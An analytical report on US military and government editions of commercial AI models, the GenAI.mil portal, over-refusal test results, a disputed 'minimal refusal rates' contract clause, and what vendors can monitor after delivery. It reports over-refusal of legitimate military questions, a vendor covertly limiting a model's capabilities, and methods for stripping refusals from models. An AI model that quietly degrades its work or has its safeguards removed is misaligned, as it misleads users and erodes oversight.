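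Companies can also do weapons work through other programmes. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February that SpaceX and xAI had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The report relied on people familiar with the matter and described the contest as new. Even the complete, unredacted 2025 agreements might therefore contain nothing about the most direct weapons work that one of the four companies has sought.

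## The four companies' editions and the networks they run on

Only Anthropic, of the four companies, has announced a government model and listed how it differs from the public one. The other three mostly supply their public models in a more secure setting, in some cases with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and xAI also offer custom models for national security but have published almost nothing about them. Since August 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI's new owner, SpaceX, have shared one unclassified portal, GenAI.mil.

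### Claude Gov

Agencies were already using Claude Gov when Anthropic announced it in June 2025. The company advertised four differences from its public models:

- fewer refusals when a user works with classified information
- a better understanding of intelligence and defense documents
- greater skill in languages and dialects that matter to national security
- better interpretation of complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis

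Only the first of the four differences concerns refusals, and it is narrow, since a model that accepts a page marked Secret may still decline to help plan a strike. Anthropic said these models had passed the same safety testing as its other models, but it published no scores for any of the differences, so outsiders can't tell how large they are.

Claude Gov is almost certainly a separately trained model, because a more secure server would not improve a model's performance in a dialect. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, called the models "custom-built" in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic has not said whether it trained them from scratch or further trained an existing Claude model, but further training is more likely because it is far cheaper.

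Anthropic's models reached the government mostly through other companies. Agencies could already get two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. They could also get Claude through Palantir, and contractors built it into products they sold to the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency could therefore depend on Claude without buying anything from Anthropic.

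Claude Gov runs on classified networks, presumably under approvals for the partners' own classified systems. A person familiar with it told Nextgov/FCW that it could operate in Top Secret settings. Claude's published security approvals include June 2025 authorisations from the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government. Those authorisations cover only unclassified data, and the Top Secret clearance is for the company rather than the model.

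It is also unclear how many people could use Claude Gov. At launch, Anthropic limited it to staff working in classified environments. Two months later, in August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement that, according to the district court, would deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Most people who work there never use a classified network. Either Anthropic had widened access, or the name now included a second product for unclassified work. The second explanation fits better with the approvals Claude had received in June.

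Even while the department was moving its classified work off Claude, the government remained interested in Anthropic's newer models. The court noted in August 2026 that officials were discussing using one of them, Mythos, in several sensitive settings.

### OpenAI for Government and ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government in June 2025 to cover everything it sells to federal, state and local governments. Customers included Pennsylvania state employees, who were trying ChatGPT on routine tasks, and the national laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The main products were ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations, and ChatGPT Gov, for public agencies. OpenAI promised its "most capable models" through both, which suggests that buyers get the same models as the public, with more secure hosting.

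In the announcement, OpenAI also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but it did not name them, describe their training or identify a customer. They may be the "Mission Models" mentioned in the later contract papers, but neither OpenAI nor the department has confirmed this.

ChatGPT Mil, the edition on GenAI.mil, is newer and better documented. The Department of War launched it on 31 August 2026 for documents up to Impact Level 5. A defense official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said it was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". This probably refers to separate hosting rather than a separately trained model, because the official was explaining why controlled information needs its own computing environment, and Semafor had reported in February that OpenAI was supplying the same ChatGPT as the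 public uses. DefenseScoop has called the models on the portal "government-tuned", without explaining what the tuning involved.

OpenAI runs the edition in an authorised government cloud. It has promised to keep the department's data there and not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". That wording does not rule out using the data to train models that OpenAI makes only for the government.

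Getting the product onto the portal took more than six months. Work began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to launch in early July. A former defense official who had worked on such tests told Nextgov/FCW that they were "arduous". The team has to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape.

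### Gemini for Government

Google Cloud (2025) described Gemini for Government as a platform that combines Google's AI models, agent-building software and a commercial cloud approved at FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5. Agencies can connect the platform to their own data stores. Civilian agencies can buy it too.

Google has been the most direct about supplying its public model. According to Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector*, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told customers that "the same Gemini model" in the public cloud was also available on Google Distributed Cloud, software that lets customers run Google's cloud in their own data centres, without an internet connection if necessary. Kurian was not discussing GenAI.mil, where Google, like xAI, reportedly removed some restrictions from its model. A Department of War article called the edition there "a specialized version"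 of Gemini, but neither Google nor the department has described any special training.

Google had a system approved for classified data before it won its 2025 award. In May 2025, Google Cloud announced that Distributed Cloud, which already had a Top Secret authorisation, had also received one at Impact Level 6. Google had planned since the previous autumn to offer Gemini on Distributed Cloud for Secret and Top Secret work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google looks to spearhead AI adoption in the public sector* (2024).

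These approvals show that the department could have run Gemini on classified data, but not that it did. Under Secretary Emil Michael suggested the department had made little use of the option. Looking back on the break with Anthropic, he told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent reported.

### Grok for Government

xAI sold its government line to federal agencies through the GSA schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices. It reserved the custom models for "specific customers" and promised versions for classified networks "soon". Like OpenAI, it did not describe how any custom model differed from the public one.

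In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced a wider agreement with xAI that gave agencies an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions that met FedRAMP and Impact Level requirements. The phrase suggests that the basic subscription did not yet meet them, so an agency that bought Grok early could not assume it was cleared for sensitive data.

Grok took longer than ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil. The department signed an agreement for it in December 2025 and aimed to deploy it in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. It arrived on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil, approved for Impact Level 5. By then SpaceX owned the models, and the product had become "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government work.

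The December plan included "real-time global insights" from X, Elon Musk's social network. Such a feed could alert staff to breaking events, but anyone trying to mislead the US military could also post on X. The Department of War did not mention the feed when it announced the August launch, so it is unclear whether users have it. It did list a choice of faster or more thorough reasoning, saved projects, and "playbooks" that store a way of doing a task for others to reuse, none of which requires a specially trained model.

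### Editions for classified networks

Agreements in May 2026 opened the classified networks to more suppliers. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, the AI developer Reflection, and the cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are to make their products available at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for Secret data, so Level 7 is presumably for Top Secret or above.

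The department did not announce which models would run in which company's cloud, or whether any would be custom versions. Michael said that by September staff were using ChatGPT and Grok in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The public therefore knows least about the editions closest to military operations. The unclassified portal at least has launch announcements and comments from users.

### How GenAI.mil grew

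GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. The Department of War promised access and free training for all its civilian employees, contractors and military personnel, more than three million people (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Posters went up around the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed staff to urge them to start using the portal. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had expected Claude to join as well, but the dispute over Anthropic's limits ended that plan.

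The number of people who had used the portal passed 1.2 million in April 2026. It reached 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The newest figure, more than 2 million, counts users in a single week rather than all users to date. Graham (2026) reported it on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, citing a senior defense official.

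Two million users in a week is hard to reconcile with the total of "over 1.7 million" that the department gave on 31 August. ChatGPT may have attracted several hundred thousand new people in three weeks, but the August total was probably out of date, since it was nearly the same as the one from early July. If the September figure is right, well over half of the department's personnel used the portal in a single week.

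The earlier totals don't show heavy use. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, an average of about 44 each in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. Many users had joined only recently, and a minority presumably wrote most of the prompts.

Pressure from leaders also drove some of the growth. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering directorate, told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil (*Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). Another official told the publication that nobody on their team may bring in a piece of work without running it through AI at least once.

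The evidence on productivity is mostly anecdotal. Glassman said a short-staffed team had used the portal to write a report to Congress and had called the report their best in five years. He did not identify the report, and he doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gains.

### What users can do there

Users need a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a connection to the department's network to log in, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*. A green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may share. They can chat with a model, upload files and ask questions about them, save their conversations and have the model research a subject at length. Gemini can also check its answers against Google Search. The department claimed at the launch that this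 "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers, but it gave no figures.

In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the portal. ChatGPT Mil added custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up in advance for a repeated job such as filling in travel forms. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. An OpenAI official suggested that the regional commands could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements.

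OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told the outlet that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI's practical reason was that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. This is a preference rather than a published rule, and the portal's contract allows all lawful uses. Combat uses would also be hard to separate from other uses, because a supply plan for a regional command may be part of preparing for combat.

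### What users cannot do

The department approved all three of the portal's model editions at Impact Level 5, and users may not put classified information into the portal. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the portal already ran products from OpenAI, SpaceX, Google and others at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but Edwards seems to have confused GenAI.mil with the May agreements for classified networks. In the same article, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said the office was still "looking at" higher classification levels.

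The other main difficulty is connecting the portal to other software. The official who told Vincent that they worked far faster with Claude at home blamed the lack of "API access". An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and without one, staff cannot build a model into their own software.

The same official complained about being unable to build agents, but most likely meant something different by the word than the department does in its own figures. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in about two weeks, and in July the CDAO was training sailors in Hawaii to build more. An agent on the portal can be little more than a saved set of instructions and documents, while the official wanted one that could read an inbox and act in other systems. The hypothetical logistics workflow described earlier needs the official's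 kind, because the model has to query the inventory database and the software has to write entries into the tracking system.

Staff also seem to have rarely used many of the agents they built. By late May, CDO Magazine reported about 870,000 agent sessions, or fewer than nine per agent if there were 100,000 agents. The department's 1 May count put the number of agents in the hundreds of thousands, which would make the average even lower. Stanley's figure at the end of June was only "more than 100,000", so the department may be counting agents in different ways.

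Slow approvals can leave the portal with older models than the public products. Software needs an "authority to operate", formal permission to run on the department's systems. Stanley said getting one can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date. The office is testing AI agents that would write some of the compliance paperwork. The department did not give a model version when it launched Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok on the portal, so outsiders cannot measure the lag. The 31 August additions appear to be the latest.

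### The editions compared

In the table, "cleared for" refers to the approval of the hosting system. "Level" means Impact Level.

| Edition | Model | Who may use it | How it arrives | Cleared for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Separately trained | At first, staff in classified environments; the GSA agreement later covered all three branches | Partners' platforms | Reportedly up to Top Secret; Claude has FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5 |
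| ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov | Apparently the public models | Federal, state and local governments | Secure hosting, without details at the launch | Not given at the launch |
| ChatGPT Mil | Probably the public model | Defense Department personnel | GenAI.mil, in a government cloud | Level 5 |
| OpenAI's custom national security models | Custom, with no public description | Selected customers | Not published | Not published |
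| Gemini for Government | Public model, reportedly with some restrictions removed on GenAI.mil | Government agencies, including all Defense Department personnel | Google's commercial cloud; GenAI.mil | FedRAMP High and Level 5 |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Same as the public model | Customers that run Google's cloud themselves | The customer's own data centre | Level 6 and Top Secret |
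| Grok for Government | Probably the public model, reportedly with some restrictions removed on GenAI.mil | Federal agencies, including all Defense Department personnel | GSA agreements; GenAI.mil | Level 5 on GenAI.mil |
| xAI's custom models | Custom, with no public description | "Specific customers" | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, Google and SpaceX models under the May 2026 agreements | Not published | Users of classified networks | Palantir's Maven for ChatGPT and Grok; otherwise not published | Levels 6 and 7 planned |

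## How a model is made to refuse less

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies to have advertised a government edition that refuses less than its public models. The Defense Department proposed a contract clause under which OpenAI would provide something similar, but OpenAI says it rejected the clause. The changes a company must make to deliver such a model depend on what causes the refusals.

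### How training produces refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At this point it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. The company then trains it to behave as an assistant, a stage known as post-training, and most refusals come from this stage.

FitzGerald and colleagues name two common methods for training a model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the company gives the model example requests with the answers it should produce, and for a dangerous request that answer is a refusal. In preference tuning, people or other AI models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse.

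Companies choose the training examples carefully because the model generalises from them instead of checking each request against a list. It will therefore refuse some dangerous requests that nobody thought to include, but also some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Military vocabulary can cause these mistaken refusals, and political topics seem to as well. Johns and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Next 80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused questions about the law of neutrality, which governs how countries outside a war must behave. They suspect that mentions of borders and sovereignty triggered restrictions on political topics.

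Companies also write a document describing the behaviour they want and use it to guide this training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Under Secretary Emil Michael has objected to it directly. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, Michael told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built in, which could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". His complaint is about training, which Anthropic could have left unchanged even if it had signed every contract term the department wanted.

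### What changes refusals afterwards

A company can train a finished model further on new examples, such as a targeting officer's question followed by a full answer. This changes the model itself, so the effect carries over wherever the model runs. The examples must also include requests the edition should still refuse, or the training may weaken refusals the company meant to keep.

Teaching a model about military subjects is not enough to make it refuse less. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The new model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their tests of military knowledge. But when FitzGerald and colleagues later gave it the 221 requests written by Army veterans, it refused 96.7% of them, compared with 97.0% for the original gpt-oss-20b.

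A company can train an edition on defense data and still deliver a model that refuses as often as the public one, so Anthropic's 2025 plan to fine-tune prototypes on the Defense Department's data is not in itself evidence that those prototypes would refuse less.

The choice of starting model probably matters more than military training. EdgeRunner's other military model, a tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2 from the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8% of the same requests. The test did not include the untuned Mistral model, so we don't know how much EdgeRunner's training contributed. But military training changed gpt-oss-20b little, so the Mistral model was probably much more willing to answer from the start.

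Removing refusals from a finished model can also make it worse at other tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to suppress refusals, and the share of the veterans' requests it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. A more heavily altered version answered about 93% of the requests, but its scores on the military tasks fell by 14%. The drop was 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft and 4% on cyber operations. The researchers read through the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

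That could be a bad trade for a soldier, who can tell from a refusal that the answer is missing but may mistake a wrong answer about an aircraft for a right one. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend building military models without the safety examples that cause these refusals, instead of trying to undo the training later. They would remove only the behaviour that stops soldiers from carrying out a mission and keep other safety behaviour. The advice suits EdgeRunner's business, but the measured losses support it.

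The organisation running a service can also change what a model refuses without retraining it, by putting standing text, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. The prompt might state that the users are cleared intelligence analysts and that their documents will carry classification markings. The same model can then respond differently to different customers.

However, an instruction can reduce refusals only as far as the model's training allows. Companies generally train models to keep some refusals, such as those on biological weapons, regardless of instructions. The model also cannot check whether the users really are analysts. But the company knows who the customer is from the contract and the login system, and can choose which model and instructions to provide accordingly.

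Even an ordinary setting can greatly change how often a model refuses. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' requests when it answered immediately and 83.3% when it reasoned first. The Grok edition on GenAI.mil offers a similar choice between speed and thoroughness. The figures may not apply to that edition, which reportedly has fewer restrictions than the public model, but an officer who chose the thorough setting could get more refusals without knowing why.

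Press reports often fail to distinguish between these changes. Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "lift all guardrails" for government users on unclassified systems, but Semafor reported in more detail that ChatGPT kept its usual guardrails. "Guardrails" can mean training, software outside the model or a contract clause, and in OpenAI's case Built In's description is probably true only of the contract.

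### Two kinds of loosening

Models refuse some requests only because they contain classified or military material. If an analyst pastes in an intercepted message marked Secret and asks for a translation, a public model may refuse because a document with that marking on the open internet is probably a leak. On a classified network, the marking is routine and translating the message is ordinary work.

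The public model refuses other requests because it treats the help itself as harmful. For example, an officer might ask how to disable an enemy's air defence computers, or which of six buildings to strike first. The model would still refuse these requests if the markings were removed. Whether it should answer depends on who is asking and what authority they have.

A rough test of which change a request needs is whether the public model would answer it with the markings and jargon removed. If it would, the edition only has to stop refusing because of the wording. If it wouldn't, the company has to decide that these users may have help it denies to everyone else. Some requests need both changes, such as asking which buildings to strike based on a Secret report.

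Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which doesn't mention requests for help with violence, hacking or surveillance. The models probably refuse less on some of those subjects too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for the department's suppliers of Claude permitted offensive cyber operations, which the commercial policy did not. That permission would have been of little use if the model had refused every request to attack a computer system. But this is an inference from the contract terms, and Anthropic has not published a list of what Claude Gov will answer that the public Claude won't.

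A government edition is meant to avoid refusals like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered in 2025. The district court attributed those refusals to the agency's use of the commercial Claude "rather than a specially tailored Claude Gov model".

The court did not describe the refused prompts, so it is unclear which kind of loosening the agency needed. Questions about dangerous germs are the most likely candidates. Asking how to clean a hospital room after an anthrax case is harmless whoever asks, and if a model refuses, the word "anthrax" has triggered the refusal. A question about how to grow anthrax is alarming from a stranger but may be routine from a government laboratory. An edition for the agency would have to answer the cleaning question for everyone, and the growing question, if at all, only for staff whose work requires it.

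Anthropic seems to have dealt with the problem by arranging different access rather than building a new model for the agency. In a message to the Defense Department during their later contract talks, the company called the issue "now almost resolved", so the fix took some time even though nobody involved seems to have opposed it.

### How often models refuse military questions

A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model refuses, and an over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Both of the published military tests discussed here use only legitimate requests, so their refusal rates are over-refusal rates. Johns and colleagues call theirs the "false refusal rate".

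Besides the veterans' 221 requests, FitzGerald and colleagues used two larger sets written by AI models. Three models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' requests for the first set. Another model wrote the second, which contains 1,047 questions under 62 headings, such as drone swarm coordination. The researchers consider this second set the least realistic of the three, and some of its questions have no answer. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without identifying the carrier.

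To count refusals, the researchers first searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If they found one, a second AI model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the model lacked the information. They had tried using the second model alone, but it often marked complete answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training and diverted it from the task. Three judging models agreed on at least 98.6% of cases, but the researchers had not yet systematically compared the models' verdicts with human ones.

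The table gives some of the results, as percentages, for models from the four companies that hold the 2025 agreements. It also includes DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that had the lowest refusal rate on the veterans' requests.

| Model | Answered | Deflected or blank | Refused | Refused, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 7.6 | 25.8 | 8.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 19.3 | 33.5 | 25.7 |
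| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 0.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 14.9 | 45.1 | 29.3 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.7 | 60.3 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 0.2 | 83.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 87.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 80.5 |

The six OpenAI models in the test refused between 87.3% and 97.3% of the veterans' requests, far more than the Claude and Gemini models did. If the department's staff had seen similar refusal rates, that would help explain why the department wanted a contract clause about refusals from OpenAI. The paper cannot have been the reason, because FitzGerald and colleagues published their results in March 2026, after the clause was written.

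The refusal rate also leaves out blank and evasive replies, which are no more useful than refusals to a soldier who needs an answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused less often than Grok 4.1 Fast run without reasoning, but it answered fewer requests because almost a fifth of its replies were blank or evasive. The share of requests answered is a better measure of usefulness, provided someone also checks that the answers are right.

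Johns and colleagues put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models, and only six of the models refused any. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, DeepSeek R1 seven, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B six each, Claude 3.5 Haiku three and Llama 4 two. These counts may be too high, because the researchers counted any reply that did not choose A, B or C as a refusal, and a model can fail to pick a letter for other reasons.

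Johns and colleagues argue that rare refusals still matter because they tend to involve serious questions, such as when troops may fire or how to treat detainees. That pattern would be a real problem in a headquarters, but seven or nine refusals are too few to establish it. The paper's account of the refusals is also not quite consistent, since it says DeepSeek R1 refused seven questions but counts refusals in nine categories of question.

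DeepSeek R1 was among the models most likely to refuse in this test and the least likely in the other. A model can answer a blunt request for tactical help and still refuse a question about the rules, so neither ranking would be a safe basis for choosing a model. The department would learn more by testing the models on a sample of what its own staff ask.

Neither test included a government edition from any of the four companies, and none of them appears to have published a refusal rate for its own edition. There is fairly good indirect evidence that Claude Gov did not refuse a large part of the work. Anthropic wrote in its complaint against the department that Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model. The district court also cited testimony that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.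 Both statements come from Anthropic, but they would be surprising if refusals had been common.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The disputed copy of amendment P00003, which the government released to The Intercept, defines OpenAI's "Mission Models" as "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". Unlike Anthropic's claim about Claude Gov, this wording is not limited to classified material, so it could cover a translation of a Secret document, a plan for an air strike or a request that the law forbids. It also specifies no target rate or set of test requests. The low refusal rate appears in a definition, while the work OpenAI would owe is the testing and refinement. The department would have had difficulty proving a breach, but the clause would have made clear that the models were supposed to refuse less.

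Both sides' accounts suggest that the department asked for this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans described the document as an earlier draft "proposed by the Department". The dispute is over whether the two sides removed the wording before or after OpenAI signed.

The signed paper of 6 February 2026 suggests that OpenAI accepted the clause, as does the government lawyer's first answer, withdrawn within hours, that the released copy was the final text. The reversal looks bad for the department, but an honest mistake could also explain it. OpenAI had its own copy of the contract and could have spotted the wrong file at once, while a lawyer relying on the department's records might not have. Trevor Tiedeman, the official who handled The Intercept's questions, spoke of "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract, which is consistent with a mistake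 but does not explain how it happened.

The two denials differ. Evans said that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said only that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with the company. Bliss's statement would still be true, and Evans's false, if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had dropped it three weeks later, when they signed the version for classified networks.

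OpenAI's denial is probably accurate. It is specific, and the lawsuit that produced the disputed copy may also produce the signed one, which would immediately expose a false statement. OpenAI could have settled the argument by releasing the page, but it did not give The Intercept the full contract. The Intercept disclosed that it sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. That conflict is a reason to read its interpretation with some care, but it doesn't change what the released document contains.

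Even if the clause was rejected, OpenAI might supply more than its public models. The blacked-out section on Mission Models in the later contract may describe a model that refuses less, under a different definition, or one that is better at military work but refuses as often as before.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The wording doesn't require that, since a company could reduce refusals of legitimate requests while still refusing prohibited ones and running separate safety software. But Khlaaf has identified a weakness in the phrase, because a model without safeguards would meet the definition at least as well as a carefully adjusted one.

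### What a target of minimal refusals rewards

To illustrate the weakness, suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests, of which 950 are legitimate and 50 ask for help that the law or the contract forbids. The public model refuses 80 of the legitimate requests and 40 of the prohibited ones. The company then builds two possible government editions, A and B.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused (of 950) | Prohibited requests refused (of 50) | Overall refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Prohibited requests answered |
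|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 80 | 40 | 12% | 8.4% | 10 |
| Edition A | 5 | 5 | 1% | 0.5% | 45 |
| Edition B | 5 | 40 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 10 |

Legitimate users would notice no difference between the two editions, because each refuses five of their 950 requests, down from 80 for the public model. But Edition B keeps all of the public model's useful refusals, while Edition A has lost most of them and answers 45 prohibited requests.

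A contract that required minimal refusal rates would nonetheless favour edition A, which refuses 1% of requests, over the other edition, which refuses 4.5%. A perfect model, which answered every legitimate request and refused every prohibited one, would rank last of the three with a refusal rate of 5%. A model can get below 5% only by answering some prohibited requests.

The overall refusal rate also depends on how common prohibited requests are. If only 5 in every 1,000 requests were prohibited and both editions behaved as before, edition A would refuse about 0.6% of all requests and edition B about 0.9%. The gap would be easy to overlook in a small test, although edition A would still answer nine out of ten prohibited requests.

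A better clause would set a low target refusal rate for legitimate requests and a high one for prohibited requests. Johns and colleagues similarly call for "calibrated refusals" that distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. Someone would first have to decide which requests belong in each group, and the department and its suppliers have disagreed about that.

The published tests could not check the second target because they contain no prohibited requests. Editions A and B would therefore get the same score on both tests. FitzGerald and colleagues filtered requests for illegal activities out of their 1,047 machine-written questions. That makes sense for a test of over-refusal, but a model that never refused anything could earn a perfect score.

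## What a company can see and change after delivery

During training, a company determines most of what a model will refuse. Its control after delivery depends largely on who runs the computers. Requests to a public service pass through the company's own systems, so it can inspect them, block them or send them to a different model. On the Defense Department's classified networks, the company may be unable to do any of this. The lawsuit between the department and Anthropic depended partly on this point, and the evidence filed in it is the fullest public account of what happens to a government edition after delivery.

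### Runtime safeguards on public services

The commercial version of Claude has software that can detect harmful use in real time and sometimes stop it. Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example of the control this gives the company. According to Masnick (2026), if the software flagged a risk of misuse, it passed the request to Anthropic's previous best model, which was weaker but still gave the user an answer.

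At first Anthropic hid some of these limits. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had covertly restricted the model's use for AI research and gave up the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". It kept some restrictions but made them visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older model, and developers would see the reason for a refusal. The company said it kept limits partly for national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own AI.

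A company can also withdraw a public model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic temporarily shut off access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related model for vetted organisations, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them.

### The limited safeguard on Claude Gov

Claude Gov has few of these safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a "limited monitoring safeguard" records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a request or affect the model's answer.

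The court did not say who can read the scores. Presumably the department can, or the contractor that hosts the model. In that case the safeguard helps the department check its own staff but doesn't help Anthropic detect breaches of its usage policy. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike in Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

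Claude Gov can still refuse an officer's request because of its training, although nobody at Anthropic will see the refusal.

### From handover to approval

Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it has trained the model and handed it to the department or one of the department's main contractors. The cloud providers and the department then test the model, and it goes into operational use only after they approve it.

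The testers check the model's security and behaviour. To test behaviour, they give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with baseline results for models. A translation test, for example, might use foreign-language messages that linguists have already translated. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

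Most of this account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in the matter. But the government offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their arguments. His account is therefore good evidence that the tests take place, but weaker evidence that they would catch a well-hidden fault, because neither side has published the tests or their results.

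### Why a deployed model stays fixed

A trained language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. The computer uses the weights to answer questions but does not change them, so after a million questions they are the same as on the day of delivery. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because the software feeds the earlier messages back in with each new question. The district court accepted that deployed Claude models are static in this sense and cannot "degrade or change on [their] own".

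To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train another model, and the department has to test it and put it in place of the old one. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by replacing a few lines of code, but a language model has no such line for, say, advice on air defences, because its behaviour depends on huge numbers of weights acting together. The new model may well start from the old one's weights, but the department still has to test it.

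The software around a model is easier to change than the model itself. Whoever runs the system can rewrite the system prompt or connect the model to a new database. For Claude Gov, the department and its contractors presumably control these changes, since Anthropic only supplies the model. An officer who notices a sudden change in Claude's answers should probably suspect this software first.

### The Pentagon's fear of hidden changes

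Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified treating the company as a supply chain risk. In the memo, dated 2 March 2026, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

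Evidence in the litigation did not support the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April that it could not see into the deployed technology, had no technical ability to control it and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means of interfering.

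The government's position also shifted. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

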